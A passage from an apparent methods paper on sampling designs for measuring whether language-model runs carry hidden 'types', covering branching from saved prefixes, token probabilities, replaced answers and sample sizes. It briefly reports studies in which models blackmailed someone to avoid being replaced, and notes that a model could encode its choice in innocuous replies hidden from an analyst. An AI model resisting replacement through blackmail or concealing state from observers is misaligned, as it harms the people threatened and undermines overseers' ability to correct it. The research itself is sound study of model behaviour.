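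They also suggest that a B-score near zero can indicate a genuine preference. GPT-4o, for example, voted for Biden over Trump in an imagined election both in fresh contexts and throughout a conversation. But a model that chose A in 70 percent of fresh contexts and always repeated its first answer within a conversation would also have a B-score of zero. Its share of A's, averaged over many conversations, would still be 70 percent, even though the first answer in each conversation completely determined the rest. The B-score detects an effect of earlier text only if that effect changes the average shares.

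An earlier answer can also make the same answer more likely. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports an experiment in which models answered a question, received advice and answered again. They changed their answers 17.2 percent of the time when their first answer was visible and 33.2 percent when it was hidden. Because the experimenters decided whether to show the first answer, the gap comes from showing it and not from stable differences between runs.

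### Typed and sampled answers

Experimenters can write an answer into the model's turn instead of letting the model sample it. If the tokens are the same, including the markers that show whose turn it is, the model is in the same state either way. For any given text before the answer,

P(next answer is A | the model sampled A) = P(next answer is A | the experimenter inserted A).

This equation generally fails for people, because a free choice also reveals something about their lasting preferences. With a language model, we can learn the effect of inserting an answer just by watching the model sample it, as long as we compare runs whose texts differ only in that answer.

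This condition matters when the model writes reasoning. Suppose the model with two arguments writes one of them and then answers twice, with each answer depending only on that argument. The second answer is A with probability 0.62 after a first A and 0.38 after a first B. If we replace the first answer but leave the argument in place, the probability that the second answer is A does not change, so the argument produces the whole correlation. But the argument is also visible text, and typing it in would have the same effect as sampling it.

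Answers within a conversation are therefore correlated because of the visible text, even if a mixture of personas describes the sequence of answers equally well. If a language model produced the same sequences as the growing urn, and the text contained only the question and the model's answers, we would know that the model worked like the urn and not like the matching population with fixed chances.

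Some findings of G. and Lindsey seem to contradict this. They had five models each process all five models' responses to the same 20 prompts. Each model's predictions were least spread out when it processed its own responses. When asked, models could also detect whether someone else had written the start of their reply. But in these tests the model's own text and the other text contained different tokens. G. and Lindsey trace part of the difference in spread to an internal signal of how unlikely each incoming token was, which a model computes from the text. If an experimenter typed exactly what the model would have written, the model would have no difference to detect.

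The finding matters in practice because an inserted answer that the model would rarely give, or would word differently, may affect later answers in unusual ways. The same answer would have the same effect if the model sampled it, but it almost never would. If a model splits evenly between A and B, neither answer is unusual as long as the experimenter uses the model's own wording.

### Where a type can hide

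The argument assumes that the weights are fixed and that the analyst sees all of the text. The second assumption often fails for reasoning models, which write reasoning that users don't see. According to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning between turns, but their Hangman results also cover systems that keep it. When a system keeps the reasoning, runs with the same visible text can have different secrets or different types. An inserted answer may also conflict with a plan in the hidden text, so its effect may differ from that of a sampled answer.

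Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could easily keep its object in mind through such a hidden monologue, or could record the object in code in the visible conversation. For example, a model might reply "Done!" if its number is high and "OK, done" if it is low. An analyst who treated these replies as equivalent would miss the type, even though the visible text reveals it.

Memory features cause a similar problem. If a program adds notes from earlier conversations to the prompt, two conversations that both look new may start with different text.

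The weights can also differ between runs if a provider sends some calls to one version of a model and some to another. Suppose one version answers A with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1, and each receives half the traffic. If every conversation stays with one version, the runs have real hidden types, and the intraclass correlation is 0.64 even if the answers don't affect each other. If the provider picks a version independently for every call, the correlation is 0.

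### Mixtures without hidden types

A mixture can still accurately describe a model's predictions. Suppose half of the people whose writing a model learned from choose A with probability 0.75 and half with probability 0.25, and the model has learned to predict their answers perfectly. It gives A a probability of 0.5 at first, 0.625 after one A and 0.7 after two. If we sample answers from these predictions, every sequence is as likely as if each run had drawn a type at the start and kept it, even though no run has drawn one.

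Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* how such a model treats its own random choices as evidence. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and a model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model has to choose without this knowledge, it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize there, because the expert always did, although the true chance is one half. The same process occurs when a model answers a question about preferences, except that no outcome can prove it wrong. It treats its first answer as evidence about what kind of person is answering, and continues as that kind of person would.

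As with the urns, inserting an answer at random separates this kind of model from runs with real hidden types.

| Process | Probability of A after a sampled A | Probability of A after an inserted A |
|---|---|---|
| Each run has a hidden type, 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| The model predicts as if it had one | 0.625 | 0.625 |

In the second case, the types summarize how the model responds to text, that is, which answers go together and how quickly a run settles into a pattern. Shanahan and colleagues talk about many possible characters in this sense, and take no position on whether anything inside the network corresponds to a character. A researcher who fits a mixture of personas to a model's conversations can use it to predict new ones, but shouldn't conclude that a certain share of runs had each persona before the model wrote anything. To predict what follows an inserted answer, the researcher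 should update the shares of the personas as if the model had sampled that answer, which would be a mistake with people.

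## Sampling designs and what each can identify

A language model usually carries only text from one answer to the next, so an experimenter can save the text of a run and continue it many times from the same point, which a survey team can't do with people. The table compares six ways to sample a two-option choice, most of which use saved text.

| Design | Procedure | Assumption | What it identifies |
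|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts | Ask once in each of many new conversations | Runs are independent | P(A) only |
| Chained | Ask repeatedly in one conversation | To measure types, earlier answers must have no effect | Correlation from types and earlier answers combined |
| Branching | Save a sampled prefix, draw n answers from separate copies, repeat with many prefixes | The saved text contains everything the model uses | The first n moments of the mixing distribution over prefixes |
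| Token probabilities | Read the probability of A after each of many sampled prefixes | The answer comes next, with no more reasoning before it | The whole mixing distribution over prefixes |
| Different questions in branches | Ask each question in its own copy of the prefix | The same as for branching | Whether a prefix shifts several answers together |
| Replaced answers | Change an earlier answer and compare the later ones | The replacement is text the model could have written | The effect of the earlier answer, and any state outside the visible text |

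### Fresh contexts and chained conversations

Fresh contexts give an unbiased estimate of P(A) and nothing else about the mixture, because no two answers share any sampled text.

In a chained design, the experimenter repeats the question in the same conversation, so the model has its earlier answers in context. In the earlier example of a model that opens with one of two arguments, A follows A 62 percent of the time and follows B 38 percent of the time. The correlation is 0.24, even though the first answer has no effect on the second. If each answer also made the model ten percentage points more likely to repeat it, the figures would be 72 and 28 percent, and the correlation would rise to 0.44. But the correlation could also be 0.44 without any tendency to repeat, if the two arguments differed more in how often they led to A. We can't tell from the chained answers which explanation is right.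 A model may also tend to vary its answers, for example when it is repeatedly asked for a random digit, and this can hide real differences between runs.

### Branching from a saved prefix

In a branching design, the experimenter lets the model write up to a chosen point, saves the text, and draws one answer from each of n separate copies. They then repeat this with many newly sampled prefixes. If the branch point comes just after the argument, the correlation in our example is 0.24 whether or not the model tends to repeat itself, because no branch contains another branch's answer. The remaining 0.20 of the chained correlation is the effect of the first answer.

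The branches are independent given the prefix, because the program makes new random draws for each. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) checked this on two models with eight billion parameters, cutting reasoning texts at every token or sentence and drawing up to 1,000 continuations from each point. If the continuations are independent draws from one distribution, the error in the answer shares should shrink in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations. This is a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes, and the measured slopes were between −0.48 and −0.49. The study followed only one text per question, the one the model writes at temperature 0, so it shows how one run settles on its answer. Finding out how runs differ requires many sampled prefixes.

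Counting the run's original answer as one of the draws saves a call. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) does this by cutting each reasoning text at a fixed fraction of its length, regenerating the rest, and checking whether the answer is the same. Correct answers recur more often than wrong ones, so the method can use agreement as a sign of reliability. But cutting at a fixed fraction causes a problem for estimating a mixture, because the position of the cut depends partly on the length of the original ending. The original answer therefore may not be independent of the prefix's other features in the way a new draw is. Cutting after a fixed number of tokens avoids this, as does discarding the original ending and drawing two new ones.

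### Where to place the branch point

The measured correlation depends on where the experimenter cuts the text, as the table shows for the model with two arguments.

| Branch point | Probability of A after the prefix | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.5 in every run | 0 |
| After the argument | 0.7 or 0.2 | 0.24 |
| After the answer | 1 or 0 | 1 |

The first row can mislead anyone who branches too early. If the model has sampled nothing before the branch point, every prefix is the same and the correlation is zero, however much the runs would later diverge. The same happens if the model has written only a fixed reply, such as the "DONE" in Shkolnikov's guessing game, or if it wrote the prefix at temperature 0. In these cases, a correlation of zero doesn't show whether the model's reasoning leads different runs to different answers.

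Cutting late causes the opposite problem, because the text may have already settled most of the choice. The arithmetic experiments of Zhang and colleagues showed that even a cut that seems to come before the verdict can be too late. The choice can also settle suddenly. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Until the 34th token of its reply, most continuations ended in the correct answer, the actor Robin Tunney. At that token, the distribution collapsed to a wrong answer, Mia Sara.

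Cutting every reasoning text at the same position catches runs at different stages of settling on an answer. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) sampled continuations at successive points in reasoning texts by sixteen open models. They define commitment as the first point from which one answer's probability stays at or above a threshold, such as 0.8, until the end, and express it as a fraction of the text's length. Differences between texts by the same model on the same set of problems accounted for about 64 percent of the variance in this fraction. Some of that variance presumably reflects problem difficulty, but at the halfway point some runs would still be committed to an answer and others undecided.

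The right branch point depends on the claim. To test whether runs take on a character before the question appears, a researcher could have the model write a short introduction of itself, save it, and add the question only in the branches. To measure how much the reasoning determines the answer, a researcher should branch at several points and report the results at every point. In either case, adding a question in a branch changes the text that the answer is based on. Shkolnikov calls it "deferred commitment" when someone mistakenly treats such an answer as proof that the model had already made the choice.

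### Resampling a hiring decision

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to study whether the open model Qwen3-8B would choose to interview a candidate for a mid-level job in information technology. The prompts paired résumés with names that suggest a Black or White man or woman. They selected eight prompts on which the model's answers varied. The answers were close to an even split, with an average of 46.3 percent yes.

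For each of the eight prompts, they generated 500 reasoning texts and then resampled the rest of each text once from every sentence. After grouping similar sentences, they estimated the effect of each group as the average of

P(yes, given the text up to and including the sentence) − P(yes, given the text before it).

Remarks that the candidate's earlier job was more senior pushed the model strongly toward no. Mentioning an unrelated strength, such as speaking two languages, often hurt the candidate too. Sentences sampled well before the answer had already shifted the odds, so the near-even split did not come only from randomness at the final token. The data could also be used to estimate the intraclass correlation directly. At any given sentence, a text's original answer and its resampled answer share a prefix, which gives up to 500 pairs per prompt.

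In another experiment, Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid replacement. They took 20 texts per model and drew 100 continuations from each sentence. This gives precise probabilities for each text, but all the texts had ended in blackmail, so they are not a random sample of the model's runs. This selection would distort an estimate of the mixing distribution. For example, suppose half the runs are of a type that chooses A with probability 0.75 and half are of a type that chooses it with probability 0.25. Branching only from runs that ended in A would give an estimate of 0.625 for P(A) instead of 0.5.

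In a third experiment, a choice settled gradually. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer and collected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then put the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The text carried the hint's influence after the hint was gone, much as it would carry the influence of a type.

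### Reading token probabilities after each prefix

If the answer is the next thing the model writes after the prefix, the experimenter can read its probability instead of sampling answers. Each sampled prefix then gives one exact value of p, apart from hardware effects, and a histogram of these values over many prefixes estimates the mixing distribution. Identifying m types no longer requires 2m − 1 draws per prefix. The experimenter also doesn't have to guess m, because nearly equal types appear as nearby peaks and a continuous spread of types appears as a continuous spread of values.

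Sun and Zhang's diaper experiment provides the necessary numbers, although they used them for another purpose. Dividing the average variance of the probabilities for Pampers (0.0046) by that of the choices (0.1109) gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.04. This is the share of the variance in choices that the sampled opening of the reply explains. It is probably slightly too high, because the probabilities varied a little between runs even at temperature 0. At 34 cents, where the brands split the choices about evenly, the variance of the probabilities was also far below that of the choices. The correlation can't fall as the cut moves later, and this cut is the last one possible before the brand name, so the earlier text settled little of the choice and GPT-4o made most of it by a random draw at the brand name.

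The openings in that study were short, with an average of about five tokens before the brand, and ten combinations of opening and brand covered 95 percent of all replies. Replies that began "I would choose to buy" named Pampers over Huggies 89 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those that began "I would choose". This gap may not reflect a difference between types, because the counts pool all 16 prices and the model may have used one opening more often when Pampers was cheap. Types have to be compared within one prompt so that the prices are the same.

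Some answers are longer than one token or have several acceptable wordings. Zhang and colleagues multiply the token probabilities within each wording, then add the products across wordings. The result depends on which wordings the list includes, and longer wordings tend to get lower probabilities.

The method fails if the model would have gone on reasoning. Suppose that a model forced to answer halfway through its reasoning would answer A with probability 0.9. If it continues instead, half of the continuations raise an objection to A and end in B, and the rest still end in A with probability 0.9. The true probability of A from that point is then 0.45. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define their target quantity as an average over all the reasoning that could follow. They estimate it by sampling continuations and running them to the end, which a forced answer partway through cannot replace.

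### Asking different questions in separate branches

A prefix may settle one answer without establishing anything like a persona. To find out, an experimenter can put several different questions to separate copies of the same prefix. Let p and q be a prefix's probabilities of answering A to two questions. The branches are independent given the prefix, so the covariance between the two answers equals the covariance between p and q. Dividing it by the spread of each gives

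r = Cov(p, q) / √(Var(p) × Var(q)),

where two branches per question supply the variances.

Suppose half of the prefixes answer A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, on both questions. If the same prefixes favor A each time, the answers to the two questions have a correlation of 0.64 and r is 1, as we would expect from a persona that holds both views. If the prefixes that favor A on the first question are no more likely to do so on the second, both correlations are zero, even though each answer is still quite stable. Reasoning about the first question would often produce this pattern, since it may contain nothing relevant to the second.

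With many questions, we can summarize how far the answers move together. Suchecki and Florès use the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the answers. With 15 questions, PR is 15 if all the answers are uncorrelated and 1 if they all move together. It was 9.67 for their human respondents, 5.31 for GPT-5-mini and 5.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that the simulated answers vary along fewer dimensions than people's do, and suggest that the models rely on a few statements of personal values in the prompt. For personal responsibility for climate change, the persona's attitude to nature accounted for 62 percent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25 percent for people.

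Randomness also raises this ratio, because it weakens every correlation. Some of the gap between people and models may come from noisier human answers. A model that answered every question by tossing a fair coin would score 15, so a high ratio in a branching experiment could mean a many-sided persona or no persona. The variance between prefixes on each question distinguishes these two cases.

### Replacing an earlier answer

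Branching can mislead if a service keeps hidden reasoning or notes outside the saved text. To test for this, the experimenter can continue one set of conversations after a sampled A and enter the same visible text, including the A, into a set of new conversations. If the next answer depends only on the visible text, its distribution is the same in both sets. With hidden types that choose A with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the probability of another A would be 0.625 in the first set and 0.5 in the second, as in the earlier comparison of sampled and inserted answers. About 190 conversations per set would give an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

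To measure the effect of the answer itself, the experimenter changes the A to a B and leaves everything before it unchanged. The wording of the replacement matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were considering blackmail. Sentences written by hand, taken from another model or taken from the same model in another context had no effect on the nearby text about a quarter of the time, compared with 11 percent for sentences the model had produced itself at that point. An experimenter can get replacements from the model itself by drawing replies from one prefix until it has given both an A and a B, and then continuing from each. If the model gives each answer half the time, getting the other answer takes two more draws on average. If the reply includes reasoning, this method measures the effect of the reasoning and the answer together.

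### How many prefixes and how many draws

Suppose a model splits evenly between A and B, and an experimenter draws two answers from each prefix. The two agree with probability q = 0.5 + 0.5ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, so the experimenter has to show that more than half of the pairs agree. For a one-sided test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation, the usual approximation for the number of prefixes is

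N = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]².

A correlation of 0.1 gives q = 0.55 and requires about 620 prefixes, while a correlation of 0.5 gives q = 0.75 and requires about 23. Binomial probabilities confirm both figures. To reject a coin toss, the test needs at least 331 agreeing pairs with 620 prefixes and at least 16 with 23. But 23 prefixes would detect a correlation of 0.1 only about 12 percent of the time, so a null result from a small experiment is weak evidence for a coin toss.

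When the split is uneven, the experimenter should test the correlation instead of the agreement rate. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 still takes about 620 pairs.

Taking more draws per prefix quickly reduces the total number of draws needed, because n draws from one prefix form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The next table gives approximate numbers for detecting a correlation of 0.1 that comes from two equally common types, which choose a given option with probabilities 0.66 and 0.34.

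| Draws per prefix | Prefixes needed | Total draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 620 | 1,240 |
| 3 | 220 | 660 |
| 5 | 75 | 375 |
| 10 | 22 | 220 |

A sample of 22 prefixes is a poor basis for describing the mixture, even though taking ten draws from each looks efficient here, especially if the prefix is long and the answer short. The same correlation of 0.1 would arise if 5 percent of prefixes always led to A, 5 percent always led to B and the rest were equally likely to lead to A or B. A sample of 22 would then miss all of the fixed prefixes about one time in ten. Taking more draws per prefix doesn't help estimate the shares of the types. With two equally common types, the estimated share of each has a standard error of at least 11 percentage points with 22 prefixes and at least 2 points with 620.

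An extra draw from the same prefix improves the estimate of P(A) less than a draw from a fresh context. If ρ is the correlation between draws from the same prefix, n of them estimate P(A) as precisely as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent draws. At ρ = 0.5, 1,000 answers from 100 prefixes (10 each) give about the same precision as 182 answers from separate contexts.

A reasonable first experiment would use several hundred prefixes with three to five draws each. Three draws are enough to identify two types if there are only two, and the fourth and fifth make it possible to check that assumption. Where neighboring branch points give similar results, pooling them can further reduce the number of draws needed. Bigelow and colleagues found that the answer distribution stays nearly flat over long stretches of text, with sharp changes at a few points. Smoothing within the flat stretches helped as much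 as drawing about five times as many continuations when they had drawn 5 per point, and 3.3 times as many when they had drawn 30. At the largest changes, smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw data.

### Option order, wording and inference noise

Features of the question can create the appearance of types or hide them. Gemma 4 is an extreme case because it always chose the first-listed action in one version of matching pennies. If an experimenter randomly ordered the actions once for each prefix and kept that order in all of the prefix's branches, the branches would always agree and the correlation would be 1, even though the prefix had no influence. The correlation would be 0 if the experimenter randomized the order again for every branch.

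A crossed design separates such effects by combining every level of one factor with every level of the others. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used one to study how the style of a consumer complaint affects the remedy that an AI system awards. Two language models each rewrote 1,000 complaints about financial products in 36 styles, which stood for writers of different ages, regions, education levels and incomes. A third model, Jev, gave the probability of a monetary remedy for each version under each of the six possible orders of the three remedies. This makes 432,000 combinations, each scored once.

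The analysis treats each score as an overall mean plus a separate random term for each factor and each combination of factors:

score = μ + (complaint) + (style) + (rewriting model) + (order) + (all their interactions) + noise.

Priest estimated the variance of each term from the average squared differences in the data. The table breaks down the variance between versions of the same complaint.

| Source of variation | Share of variance, percent |
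|---|---|
| Style, where both rewriting models' versions show the same effect | 1.6 |
| Other interactions of style with rewriting model or order | 0.1 |
| Which model rewrote the complaint | 47.1 |
| Combination of complaint, style and rewriting model | 38.9 |
| Option order and inference noise | 12.4 |

Without the second set of rewrites, Priest could not have separated a text's style from its particular wording, and by these figures style would have seemed to explain about three quarters of the variation within a complaint. Each model wrote only one version per style, so the 38.9 percent could still include real style effects that differ between the two models as well as accidents of wording. A second version from each model would have separated these effects from the accidents. Rewriting also risks changing the content. One AI auditor judged that 3.3 percent of the rewrites had altered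 a fact that might matter, and the other judged that 11.7 percent had.

In a branching experiment, the prefix takes the place of the style. With 200 prefixes, two option orders, two wordings of the question and two draws for each combination, the experimenter needs 1,600 answers. Suppose answers from two branches of the same prefix have a correlation of 0.5 when they share the order and wording, and 0.3 when they differ in both. Then 0.3 reflects a leaning toward A or B that persists when the format changes, and the other 0.2 depends on how the prefix combines with a particular format. With two draws per combination, the experimenter can separate this 0.2 from the randomness of the draw.

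Repeating an identical question can't show whether rewording it would change the answer. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about models that grade text. A grader that always gives the same score to the same input has a perfect reliability of 1.000 under repetition, even if rewording the instructions changes its scores. The paper therefore tests each of 210 responses with three wordings of the scoring instruction, though it notes that three wordings give only an imprecise estimate.

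Larger changes of format can matter much more. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing memory between conversations, using five question formats with five repeats of each. The analysis covered the five models that gave enough usable answers. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6 percent depended on the format and only 12.4 percent held across formats. Hung estimates that a reliability of 0.8 would require averaging over about 38 formats. Asking the same questions more often would hardly help, because repeats reduce only the noise within a format. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for testing which brands models recommend, uses the same kind of calculation to decide whether an audit needs more repeats or more models. Averaging reduces the variance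 from each source only in proportion to how many examples of that source the design includes.

The remaining problem is noise from the service that runs the model. When Priest scored identical texts twice, Jev's preferred remedy changed in 2.5 percent of cases. GPT-4o-mini, at temperature 0, gave the same decision as in an earlier run for 97.2 percent of identical texts. If this noise is independent between calls, it counts as within-type randomness and does little harm. Noise shared by neighboring calls is more serious. If a provider changes the model version during an experiment, and the experimenter draws all the branches of one prefix before starting the next, branches of the same prefix will agree more than they should. Making the calls in random order prevents this.

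Branching at the end of the prompt is useless for finding types but is a good control for these problems. The experimenter divides calls with the same prompt into groups and sends each group the way the branches of a real prefix would be sent. Since all the calls start from the same text, any correlation within the groups beyond sampling error must come from the service.
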